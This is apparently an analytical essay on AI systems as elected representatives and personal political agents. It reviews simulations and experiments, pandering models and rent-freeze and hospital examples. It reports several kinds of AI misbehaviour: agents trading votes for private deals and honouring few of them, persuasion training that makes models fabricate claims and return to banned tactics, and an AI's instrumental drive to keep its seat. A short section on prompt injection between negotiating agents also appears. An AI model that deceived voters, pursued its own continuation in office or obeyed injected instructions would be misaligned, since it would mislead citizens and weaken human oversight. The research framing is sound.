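Two studies have simulated repeated elections with language models as both candidates and voters. In Karten, Li and colleagues' *LLM Economist* (2025), models played workers who chose how many hours to work, while a planner set their taxes. In one version, the workers read the candidates' platforms, then voted at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner.

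With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner. Their welfare scores stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a new planner had an exceptionally good tax policy, and drifted when the winner's policy was poor. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people want different things.

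The larger society found some better leaders, but its voters seldom kept anyone, and voters who choose well should also keep good leaders. Frequent replacement may have helped only because it led the society to try many tax policies. One small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played every role, so the candidates differed only in their instructions and histories.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found the opposite. Five AI agents played a game much like Koster's, and every five rounds they elected a manager who could punish and reward the others. In groups made up of copies of the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In groups that mixed models from different companies, the manager changed in only 4 of 48 elections, as the job passed between Claude and Grok.

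The voting rule helped incumbents. The candidate with the most votes won, and incumbents could vote for themselves. An incumbent could therefore win with its own vote and one more if the remaining three votes went to three different challengers. Seyedin and colleagues report that the opposition did split this way.

They treat the low turnover as a failure of democracy, but the economic models support a different reading. When the candidates are copies of the same AI model, voters have little to choose between, so replacing the manager would probably have changed nothing. In the mixed groups, agents contributed something to the common fund at least 99% of the time, and voters have little reason to remove a manager when the group is doing well. The study would be more worrying if it had shown voters keeping a bad manager when a better one was available.

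Comparing elected managers with the permanent ones the study also used tests discipline more directly. If fear of defeat improved managers, groups with elected managers should have earned more. They earned slightly less for four of the six models and slightly more for the other two. The job carried no salary in these runs, so managers had little to lose, and the discipline model would predict little effect.

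The agents did respond when the researchers added a salary, which made the job worth having because each agent was instructed to maximise its own earnings. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also did so when the job was paid, while GPT-4o still made no offers. Electoral incentives can therefore influence an AI whose goal makes office valuable, but here they led to more vote-trading, and the study doesn't show that they improved management. The parties honoured only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

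Researchers can use simulated voters to show that a set of rules permits a certain failure, such as two workers taking turns to exploit a third. They can also change one rule at a time, which no real country could do. But simulations cannot show how often human voters would behave the same way. Language models may share habits that people lack, and the simulated Korean citizens' opinions could be far from those of the people they represented. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only about five times and give no margins of error.

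The simulated officeholders are better evidence than the simulated voters, because an AI manager in a game is at least an AI system, while an AI voter is a stand-in for a person. A stronger experiment would therefore have people elect AI managers in a game like Koster's, varying whether managers could be removed and whether they gained from staying in office. If people earned more only under removable managers that gained from staying in office, discipline would work on AI systems. If people earned more under both kinds of removable manager, selection would be enough, and AI representatives would not need an incentive to keep their seats.

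## Where winning votes conflicts with the public interest

The incentive to win re-election does no harm as long as voters reward what is good for them. That seemed unlikely in 1950, when Earl Warren, the governor of California, was up for re-election. His opponent was campaigning on Communist infiltration, and polls showed that voters were frightened. Warren had denounced a loyalty oath for university staff, but seven months later he proposed the Levering Act, which made all state employees swear a similar oath that they were not Communists. According to the political economist Kenneth Shotts, quoted in an article for Stanford's business school (Snyder, 2011), Warren knew that the act would probably not work and that it violated the spirit of the First Amendment.

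Political scientists say a representative is pandering when, to keep its seat, it supports a policy that voters now favour although it believes another would serve them better. A delegate also follows public opinion, but it does so because that is its objective. An AI that pursues only votes would pander whenever this won it more votes, so most designers would want its objective to include some concern for the public.

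### How much weight re-election can bear

A weighted objective gives each option $a$ the score

$$S(a) = w\,\Pr(\text{re-election} \mid a) + (1-w)\,W(a)$$

where $W(a)$ is the public's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on re-election. With $w$ at 1 the AI is a pure vote-seeker, and with $w$ at 0 it is a trustee.

Suppose a bill would merge two small hospitals into one safer hospital, but voters want to keep both. If the AI votes to keep both, its chance of re-election is 0.60 and public welfare is 0.40. If it votes for the merger, its chance of re-election is 0.45 and public welfare is 0.60. With a weight of $w$ on re-election and $1-w$ on welfare, keeping both scores $0.40 + 0.20w$ and the merger scores $0.60 - 0.15w$, so the AI votes for the merger only if $w$ is below about 0.57.

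This threshold depends heavily on the circumstances. In a safe seat, where the merger would lower the chance of re-election only from 0.90 to 0.88, the AI makes the better choice at any $w$ below about 0.91. The same system with the same weight can therefore vote on the merits in one constituency and pander in another. The threshold also depends on the units, and rises above 0.99 if the designer measures welfare from 0 to 100 but leaves the chance of re-election between 0 and 1.

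A large legislature lowers the threshold instead. One vote among 650 rarely decides what happens to the hospitals, but constituents still see how the AI voted. If its vote has a 1% chance of being decisive, the expected welfare at stake drops from 0.20 to 0.002, and the AI panders unless $w$ is below about 0.013. A designer can avoid this by having the AI score every option as if its vote were decisive.

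### Keeping the seat in order to do good

Setting $w$ to zero does not remove the motive to pander. A trustee that counts all the consequences of its vote will also count the good it could do in a second term. Its score for each option becomes

$$W(a) + \Pr(\text{re-election} \mid a) \times V$$

where $V$ is how much better off the public would be next term with the AI in the seat instead of its rival. Keeping both hospitals now scores $0.40 + 0.60V$, and the merger scores $0.60 + 0.45V$. The AI panders once $V$ is more than about 1.33.

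That is a small amount over a whole term, because the scale goes up to 1 for each decision and a term contains hundreds of decisions. If the AI expects to do 0.05 better than its rival on each decision, 27 decisions are enough. It will also nearly always expect to do better. On each bill it would pick the option that its own estimates rank highest, so by those estimates a rival can at best equal it. AI researchers call a goal like re-election instrumental, because the system pursues it as a means to something else.

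The AI might be right that pandering serves the public. If $V$ is 2, keeping both hospitals scores 1.60 and the merger 1.50, so the public gains. Human politicians often defend their compromises in this way. But the next term also ends in an election, and an AI that panders again then will do less good than it expected. It would probably pander on the few bills that decide elections, which are the ones its constituents care about most, and use its own judgment, as a trustee would, only on matters they hardly notice. Constituents also couldn't check its estimate of $V$, because the rival's term never takes place.

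### When officials ignore what they know

In a 2001 paper, Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron contrast leadership with pandering. Their incumbent knows more than the voters and wants to look competent, and voters may not find out before the election whether a policy worked. Snyder explains that in a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, voters re-elect an incumbent who chose the popular policy unless events prove the choice wrong, but re-elect one who chose the unpopular policy only if events prove it right.

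Suppose an official is certain that an unpopular policy is better than the popular one, and that voters will learn this before the election with probability $q$. An official who chooses the unpopular policy is re-elected only if voters learn the truth, so the chance of re-election is $q$, compared with $1-q$ for the popular policy. If $q$ is 0.3, the popular policy gives a 70% chance of re-election and the unpopular one gives 30%. If $q$ is 0.7, the figures swap, and even an official who cares only about winning would choose the better policy. For an official who is only 80% sure, the unpopular policy gives the better chance of re-election only when $q$ is above 0.625, rather than 0.5 for one who is certain.

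Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask who should make a decision in the first place: the voters, an elected official or an official who never faces an election. In their model there are two terms with one decision in each. The popular option is the right one with probability $p$. A share $s$ of officials want what voters would want if they were fully informed, and the others want the opposite. Each official weighs getting its own way now against staying in office, using the ratio

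$$\delta = \frac{\beta(G+R)}{G}$$

where $G$ is what the official gains from getting its own way, $R$ is the value of office for its own sake, and $\beta$ is how much next term counts relative to this one. Every official panders if $\delta$ is above 1. The table shows how many of the two decisions turn out right on average when voters learn nothing about results before the election. The values of $p$ and $s$ are invented.

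| Who decides | Formula | $p=0.6$, $s=0.7$ | $p=0.8$, $s=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | $2p$ | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Unelected official | $2s$ | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Elected official, $\delta$ above 1 | $p+s$ | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Elected official, $\delta$ below 1 | $s[1+s+2p(1-s)]$ | 1.44 | 1.53 |

An elected official who panders is never the best choice, because the decision made before re-election is the one a referendum would have produced, and the decision made after it is the one an unelected official would have made. When officials badly want to stay in office, an unelected official is better if voters know little about the issue, and a referendum is better if they know a lot. Elections are worth having when officials have only a weak desire to stay, since voters can then learn something from their decisions and replace those who seem to want the wrong things.

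Maskin and Tirole also favor unelected officials for technical questions and for decisions that carry a serious risk of oppressing a minority. On technical questions, an official who intends to follow public opinion has no reason to pay for research and would sooner pay for a poll. An AI can do research cheaply, but the research changes nothing if the AI votes with the poll anyway.

A designer can set $R$ to zero, so that the AI places no value on office itself. If this term's decision and next term's matter equally, $\delta$ then equals $\beta$, which is at most 1, and the AI does not pander. But if next term's decision matters three times as much and $\beta$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 2.7, and the AI panders now so that it can stay in office to make the later decision. Maskin and Tirole describe the reverse case, in which a current decision as important as going to war makes pandering less likely.

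The pressure to win votes also affects campaigns and committees. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) describes a common argument that candidates struggle to win on policies whose merits are hard to see, so they do better to promise what voters already believe is best. In the Maskin and Tirole model, binding promises make pandering worse if candidates will promise anything to win, because they then pander in both terms. An AI's published instructions could be such a promise. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* shows that legislators can have electoral reasons to misrepresent their private evidence to colleagues so that the popular policy passes. An AI that drafts bills or briefs a committee could do the same, even if it never casts a bad vote.

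Evidence from human politicians fits the models reasonably well. A 2004 study by Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. The researchers already knew that presidents follow public opinion most closely as re-election approaches, according to a report on Newswise, which carries university press releases. They found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. A president who is far ahead or far behind probably has little to gain or lose from one proposal, just as the AI in a safe seat has little to gain from saving the hospitals.

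Budget proposals can show that presidents respond to public opinion, but not whether the public would have been better off if they hadn't. Maskin and Tirole cite a study of American electricity regulators that leaves a similar question open. It found that households paid less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. Lower prices could mean that elected regulators stand up to the companies, or that they please current customers at the expense of future investment.

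### What training for votes does to campaign speeches

A representative can win votes by changing what it does or by changing what voters believe. Fung and Lessig (2023), in *Here’s what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway*, imagine a campaign machine called Clogger whose only goal is to make its client win. It writes personal messages to millions of voters without regard for truth and learns from their replies which messages work. A president who kept using it in office would choose policies only for their chance of winning the next election. An elected AI with a vote-seeking objective would choose both its policies and its messages this way.

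El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small part of this scenario. They had two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write one-paragraph campaign speeches from the biographies of 1,024 candidates for the US Congress. The models were told to be compelling but stay faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two speeches for the same candidate and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the results and tested them on another 1,024 candidates.

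El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the speeches that most voters preferred and discards the losing speeches. Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each voter thought of the speeches. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the speeches for figures that were not in the biography, which El and Zou count as disinformation, and for populist language such as "take back". The table shows each trained model's vote share against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%, and the share of speeches that GPT-4o flagged.

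| | Votes gained | Disinformation | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 6.41% | 24.97% |

The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but these figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain came from Llama trained with text feedback. The increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. These increases are also relative. The share of Qwen's speeches containing disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97%, or from about 58 speeches to 71. That difference could easily be due to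 chance, although the disinformation rate rose in all four comparisons.

A second set of simulated voters further weakens the disinformation result but supports the finding that training for votes makes speeches more populist. The first set had short biographies, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described voters by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models gained more votes, between 4.0 and 7.1 points. Populism rose by 19.3% on average, while the average change in disinformation was zero.

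The two checks are also crude. The disinformation check flags any new figure, even a true one, and the populism check looks for charged phrases that an honest candidate might well use. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 speeches for each check, which supports GPT-4o's labels but does not show that the labelled speeches would mislead anyone.

El and Zou tested only their sales task on people, who chose between product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the gain among simulated customers. Nobody has shown that human voters would prefer the trained models' speeches. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, whereas their simulated voters saw only two paragraphs.

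No one seems to have repeated the election experiment, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect in a related setting. Their models played prosecutors in mock trials built from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, and any claim the list didn't support counted as a fabrication. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor earned a substantial reward only for raising that likelihood.

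With a juror whose belief in the prosecution's case started at 10%, the prosecutor models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, raised the juror's belief by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterwards. It used false information in nearly every trial with this juror, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one. The trained models also invented claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

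Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. Wei and colleagues found that, as training went on, the models became worse at spotting their own invented claims when asked whether those claims were true. A vote-seeking AI might therefore sincerely repeat its own inventions. Logical argument also swayed the juror, but a reward based only on the result is the same for a sound argument and a false one.

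Experiments with people had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 76,977 participants in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also lowered factual accuracy. The experiments measured opinions on issues rather than votes for candidates, but they used a human audience, unlike El and Zou's election task.

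### Remedies and what they cost

A designer who wants some electoral pressure without the pandering could replace the weight with a floor. The AI would choose the option with the highest welfare among those that keep its chance of re-election above a minimum. With a floor of 0.40, it votes to merge the hospitals, because it gains nothing from raising its chance of re-election further above the minimum. With a floor of 0.50, it votes to keep both, even if the merger would raise welfare to 0.95. A floor also needs a backup rule for when the AI is so unpopular that no option reaches it. If that rule is to seek votes, the AI will disregard welfare whenever the rule applies.

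Limiting the AI to a single term removes the conflict, provided the AI gives no weight to who succeeds it, but voters then can't keep a good representative. In the Maskin and Tirole table, with $p$ at 0.6, an unelected official gets 1.40 decisions right, compared with 1.44 for an elected one who doesn't pander and 1.30 for one who does. On those numbers, losing the power to re-elect does less harm than pandering.

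Even without a legal term limit, an AI's designer could tell it to treat every term as its last and ignore how its votes affect who holds the seat next. Voters would stay free to re-elect it. A human politician couldn't make that promise convincingly. If the trained model follows its instructions, this option keeps most of the benefit of elections and seems to have the smallest drawbacks of the remedies.

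Even then, elections would favour panderers. Suppose half the AI systems in a parliament pander and have a 60% chance of re-election, while the other half don't and have a 45% chance. Panderers will make up 57% of those re-elected once and 70% of those re-elected three times in a row, although no designer told any of them to seek votes. Their share would grow faster if developers copied the winners. Rejection fine-tuning selects in much the same way, by training a model only on the outputs that scored well.

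Hiding the polls from the AI would only partly prevent pandering. If the AI couldn't predict which hospital option was popular, both options would offer the same expected chance of re-election, and it would choose the merger at any $w$ below 1. But language models already contain a good deal of information about public opinion. An AI that correctly predicts the popular option three times in four would still pander once $w$ passed about 0.73, compared with 0.57 when it can see the polls. Without polls, the AI also couldn't reliably tell voters when it was overruling them.

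Penalties for false claims apply to what the AI tells voters, not to how it votes in office. Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic their prosecutor models used, which reduced these tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Most of the reduction was in coercion, because falsehoods were harder to remove, and the penalised models became much less persuasive than the unpenalised ones. The juror model also identified the tactics, both for the penalty and for the final count, so part of the measured reduction may be tactics it failed to detect.

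Simpler fixes worked badly. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but they returned to those tactics as training continued, even when their written reasoning showed that they knew the rules. Training the models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at detection but barely changed their conduct. Combining the penalty with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, worked best.

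A party that penalises its own AI for falsehoods may lose to one that doesn't. Llama's gain of nearly five points would decide many close seats if it held among real voters. Fung and Lessig think campaigns would find such tools almost irresistible and that no side would give them up alone, so a rule against falsehoods would have to bind every candidate. Some companies already enforce such a rule on their own models. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on the election task, but OpenAI has no control over open models such as Qwen and Llama.

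An outside audit could raise $q$ by helping voters learn sooner whether an unpopular vote was right, but the auditor has to cover enough bills and judge them accurately. If it reports on 70% of major bills before the election and gets 70% of them right, voters learn the truth about only 49%, and pandering is still the better way to get re-elected. At 80% for both, they learn the truth about 64%, and leading is better. Snyder reports, from Ashworth and Shotts's work on the media, that commentators who sometimes make mistakes can increase pandering, because a politician with a good but unpopular policy may fear that they will wrongly condemn it. Longer terms would also give voters more time to see results, but would leave them with a bad representative for longer.

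Auditors who test an AI trustee for political bias could also test it for pandering. They could give it the same bill twice, once with an election a month away and once with the election four years away, or they could reverse the polls between the two tests. An AI that follows an instruction to treat every term as its last should vote the same way each time. The auditors would need the exact version that holds the seat, and enough realistic cases that the system could not distinguish a test from a real vote.

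## The case for one AI agent per citizen

An elected representative panders to keep its seat. Giving every citizen their own AI representative would remove that reason to pander. César Hidalgo, who builds tools for exploring public data, proposed this in his 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*. He called the single representative a "bottleneck" because anyone who wants to capture a democracy only has to capture the representative or the way people choose one.

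People could also vote on every bill themselves, without representatives, but they don't have the time. The US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in 2015 and 2016. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions about the talk, gives two examples of how few people vote when they can. Chile's Senador Virtual project has put Senate bills online for more than a decade, and they attract only a few thousand votes each. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

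Under Hidalgo's alternative, augmented democracy, each citizen has a personal agent that predicts how they would vote on each bill. He says he doesn't want it to replace parliaments, and suggests unofficial, non-binding trials. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine a more radical version in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. In their "massive legislature", millions of agents debate bills and then vote on them.

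### One bill, from interview to vote

Suppose the bill is a two-year rent freeze, and the citizen is the tenant who wants to stay in her flat. Her agent first has to learn her views. In Hidalgo's design, she answers questionnaires and can share data such as her reading habits, purchases and social media posts. She can withdraw any of this data at any time. She then picks a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch whenever she likes.

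The agent reads the bill and finds that it still lets landlords evict tenants to sell. Her past views show that she wants to stay, but not whether she would prefer a freeze with this loophole to no freeze, so the agent asks her. Schneier and Sanders would have agents ask whenever a person's past views don't settle the question, and let each person decide how often to be consulted. Her agent would probably vote on a bill about fishing permits without asking her.

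Next, the agents negotiate. Hers proposes a ban on these evictions during the freeze, while the agents of people who let out a single flat ask for an exemption. In Hidalgo's simpler initial version, agents only vote, and a bill with 30% in favour, 25% against and 45% abstaining goes back for rewriting until it has enough support. Agents that negotiate could reach a compromise much faster, but they might make concessions that their owners never considered.

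Finally, the agent votes and tells her how it voted and why. If it misjudged her, she can correct it, which should help it predict her next vote better. But the correction comes too late to change its vote on the rent freeze, unless the legislature keeps each vote open for a few days.

### What disappears and what remains

The tenant no longer has to accept a party's whole programme. Her agent can support a party's rent freeze and oppose its tax plans. The Brazilian experiment by Gudiño and colleagues suggests that models can learn such combinations. There is also no re-election, because the agent has no term of office and she can replace it on any day.

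The companies that supply agents would still compete for users, and this competition could reward a private form of pandering. A company whose agents agree with everything their owners believe may keep more users than one whose agents warn a tenant that the rent freeze she supports could make her lose her flat.

Even perfect agents need a rule for combining citizens' preferences into a decision. Suppose the negotiations leave three options: the two-year freeze, a permanent cap that lets rents rise only with inflation, and no change. The table shows invented preferences among them.

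| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Freeze | Cap | No change |
| 35% | Cap | No change | Freeze |
| 25% | No change | Freeze | Cap |

In this example, 65% prefer the freeze to the cap, 75% prefer the cap to no change, and 60% prefer no change to the freeze. If the agents first choose between the freeze and the cap, and then between the winner and no change, no change wins. If they start with the freeze against no change, the cap wins. If they start with the cap against no change, the freeze wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the law, even though every agent votes as its owner would.

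Agents could avoid this by ranking all the options at once. *Habermolt* describes a public website, built by Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues, where AI agents discuss questions on their users' behalf. The site picks a winner from the agents' rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of options. In a three-way cycle like this one, the method disregards the narrowest majority, so the freeze wins. The order of voting no longer matters, but 60% of citizens would still have preferred no change, and someone still has to choose the voting rule.

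The people who design the agents also keep considerable power. Suppose one company supplies agents to 40% of citizens, and an update makes 5% of those agents vote yes instead of no on a bill. Support for the bill rises by two percentage points, enough to take it from 49% to 51%.

Hidalgo's answer is to build the system like email, which many organisations run, rather than like Facebook, which one company controls. Citizens would keep their own data, and no supplier could see all of it. He admits that such systems are harder to update and improve. Competition between suppliers also gives little protection if their models make the same mistakes, and Habermolt offers some evidence that they might. Some of its users ran their own agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, but these agents submitted opinions as similar to one another as those from the website's own agents.

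### How to tell whether an agent represents someone

The tenant might judge her agent by whether it talks and votes as she would. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose instead that an agent represents someone well if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with that person present. Exact imitation is too strict, since her phrasing makes no difference to the law. But comparing the agent's statements with hers one at a time can miss important effects, because a small misstatement in the first round of a negotiation may change what everyone discusses in the second.

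Their measure of how far a set of agents falls short can be written as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ L\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(\omega^*)],\ \mathbb{E}[Q(\tilde{\omega})]\big)$$

where $\omega^*$ is the outcome with the people present, $\tilde{\omega}$ is the outcome with agents in their place, and $Q$ scores an outcome for each participant. $L$ measures the gap between the two sets of expected scores. The maximum takes the worst case over the scores and the decision procedures, $\tau$, that the designer considers. A result of zero means that the agents make no difference to how well anyone does.

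This standard suits a small committee much better than a mass vote. In a ballot of 70,000 people, one vote almost never changes the result, so an agent that voted at random would nearly always pass. A useful test would have to replace many people at once.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained two language models to write the criticisms on participants' behalf, then tested the models on people and questions not seen in training. When untrained models replaced the participants, the final statements scored significantly worse than those revised using the participants' own criticisms. With the trained models,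 the statements scored about as well.

One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point for this person, whereas the smaller one just praised the draft. The study's main weakness is that another AI model, not the participants, estimated how much each person would agree with the final statements. The agents also wrote only the criticisms, so people still had to state their own opinions first. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the agents to simulate discussions and do not advocate replacing human accountability with them.

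Habermolt is a site where each user has an agent that they can correct. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes and can join discussions on its own. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that agents fall back on their model's default position when they don't know enough about their user.

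Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one, although the site emailed users each week to ask them to review something their agent had done. Some of the others were probably satisfied. But correcting an agent changes only what it does in future, so a user whose agent has misrepresented her in twenty discussions has to find and fix each opinion herself.

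### Unequal influence

Citizens with one agent each have equal votes, but they may not have equal influence over the negotiation that decides what they vote on. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested this in 5,947 simulated discussions. In each one, agents for imaginary people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. In discussions of privacy, for example, these included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. A separate AI wrote the group's budget and revised it as the discussion went on.

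The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to what each person wanted:

$$S = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |b_i - g_i|$$

where $b_i$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each would score 80.

Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or asked for specific percentages also had more influence. Exaggerating the request helped less than stating it honestly. Whether an agent used logical argument or personal stories made no significant difference. Influence also varied with the underlying model. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most and those built on Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between.

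With so many discussions, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The results also depend on the AI that wrote the budgets, since a different one might give less weight to long messages. But any lobby could easily get its members to tell their agents to be stubborn. If everybody did this, nobody would gain an advantage and compromise would be harder.

Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, though they haven't tested this. A limit on length would be just as easy to enforce. Neither limit would help a citizen whose agent uses a weaker model, and if better models cost more, wealthier people would have more influence. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that agents could amplify the influence of elites, but adds that broad access could strengthen grassroots groups by helping them draft proposals and run campaigns.

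Schneier and Sanders are more hopeful, arguing that because poorer people vote less, equal access to agents would give them a more equal say. A government could guarantee equal access by giving everyone the same agent, but its designer would have the power that Hidalgo's marketplace is supposed to spread among many suppliers. A safer compromise might be a free public agent that people can replace, with strict limits on what any agent can do in the negotiation.

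### Manipulated inputs

Agents that negotiate have to read what other agents write, so they are open to prompt injection, as is a delegate that reads constituents' comments. A hidden instruction in an amendment to the rent freeze could lead some agents to support the amendment or misreport their owners' views. A single message could reach millions of agents while their owners are asleep. Gudiño-Rosero notes that once agents interact, the information entering the system can affect both how they represent people and what the group decides.

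Designers can train agents to treat everything they read as evidence and take instructions only from their owners, but this isn't a complete defence. A legislature could also restrict negotiation to a fixed form, such as a choice of clauses and numbers, which would leave much less room for hidden instructions. As with an AI delegate, the final check would be to ask a random sample of people for their own answers. If these differed from their agents' votes by more than sampling error, the legislature would hold the vote again without the agents.

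### Loss of civic practice

Schneier and Sanders worry most that people will lose the habit of democracy. They argue that people form their political preferences through education and debate, rather than having ready-made ones for an agent to find. If agents do the debating, people may come to accept their agent's account of their own views. A tenant who never argues with a landlord about rent has less reason to learn why a rent freeze might fail.

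Anthis and colleagues provide some evidence on this from 746 American adults, who each tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget itself. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI, and most preferred to take part themselves.

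The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. They also closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. On the study's other two measures of satisfaction, the agents closed about 58% and 40% of the gap. Direct participation also meant talking to machines, and nobody tried a discussion among humans in the study. When the researchers asked people to compare such a discussion with having an agent, opinion split evenly.

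People also changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part themselves, and by 13.9 points after an agent took part for them. Those with agents therefore seem to have reconsidered nearly as much, perhaps because of the interview or the final budget. However, some of the change in both cases may have occurred only because people filled in the same form differently the second time. A single session also cannot show what happens to people who leave their agent to vote alone for ten years.

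Defenders of personal agents reply that citizens take little part in most decisions anyway, so there is little civic practice to lose. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually vote those shares, and when the investment company Vanguard ran a pilot that let small investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did. The paper proposes giving each investor an AI agent that predicts their vote on every company resolution. The fund would add up the predictions, weighted by how much each person had invested, and vote accordingly. The agents would also explain their votes and point out resolutions their owners might care about, which could make investors more engaged.

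This reply works for company resolutions and for most of the 6,000 bills in Congress. It is weaker for national elections, since median turnout in presidential elections is 67% by Hidalgo's own figures. Replacing those elections with agents would take away a vote that most adults still cast. Defenders could keep the elections, use agents only on bills that few people follow, and require each agent to ask its owner before voting on anything contested.

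Shareholder voting would be a good place to test whether agents make their owners more or less engaged. A fund could give agents to half of a randomly chosen group of investors, then compare after several years how much each half knew about the companies they owned and how often they overruled a vote.

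## The case against an AI in an elected seat

Under the delegate, trustee, vote-seeker and personal-agent positions, software decides how to vote on laws. People who hold the fifth position reject this, whatever the software's objective. Their simplest objection is that software would do the job badly. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, points out that politicians also negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people with all sorts of problems. He finds it inconceivable that a chatbot could do this work without human supervision. But he can conceive of a more advanced AI agent doing it better than most humans, so an opponent who relies on the weaknesses of present systems may have to drop the objection later.

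Lechterman sees the same danger for democracy itself. Instrumentalist philosophers value democracy because it tends to produce good results, such as prosperity and respect for human rights. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. He argues that if it reliably produced better results than elected governments, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand it power. He concedes that on leading theories democracy may then become obsolete, and says anyone troubled by this needs a stronger case for democracy.

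Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, makes a similar point in response to the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elections with lotteries. Each of Guerrero's legislatures would have about 300 randomly selected members, who would serve for three years and handle one subject, such as agriculture. He expects them to follow public opinion more closely than politicians do and to make better laws, partly because a lobby would gain little by buying someone with a small say over one subject. Slater replies that an AI system could do even better on both counts. His imaginary system, Landru, tracks opinion constantly, gives everyone's views equal weight and doesn't need months to learn about farming. Guerrero's argument therefore supports Landru more strongly than it supports his own legislatures, if responsiveness and good laws are all that matter.

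A lasting objection therefore has to hold even if the AI decides well. Opponents have four arguments of this kind.

### Answerability

1. A representative has power over people, so it must give them reasons for its votes, take the blame for bad ones and bear some of the consequences.
2. A machine cannot do all of this.
3. A machine therefore should not be a representative.

An MP who votes for a disastrous law can lose her seat, income and reputation, and she has to live under the law herself. If an AI system votes for one, voters can remove it to prevent further mistakes, but that doesn't punish anyone.

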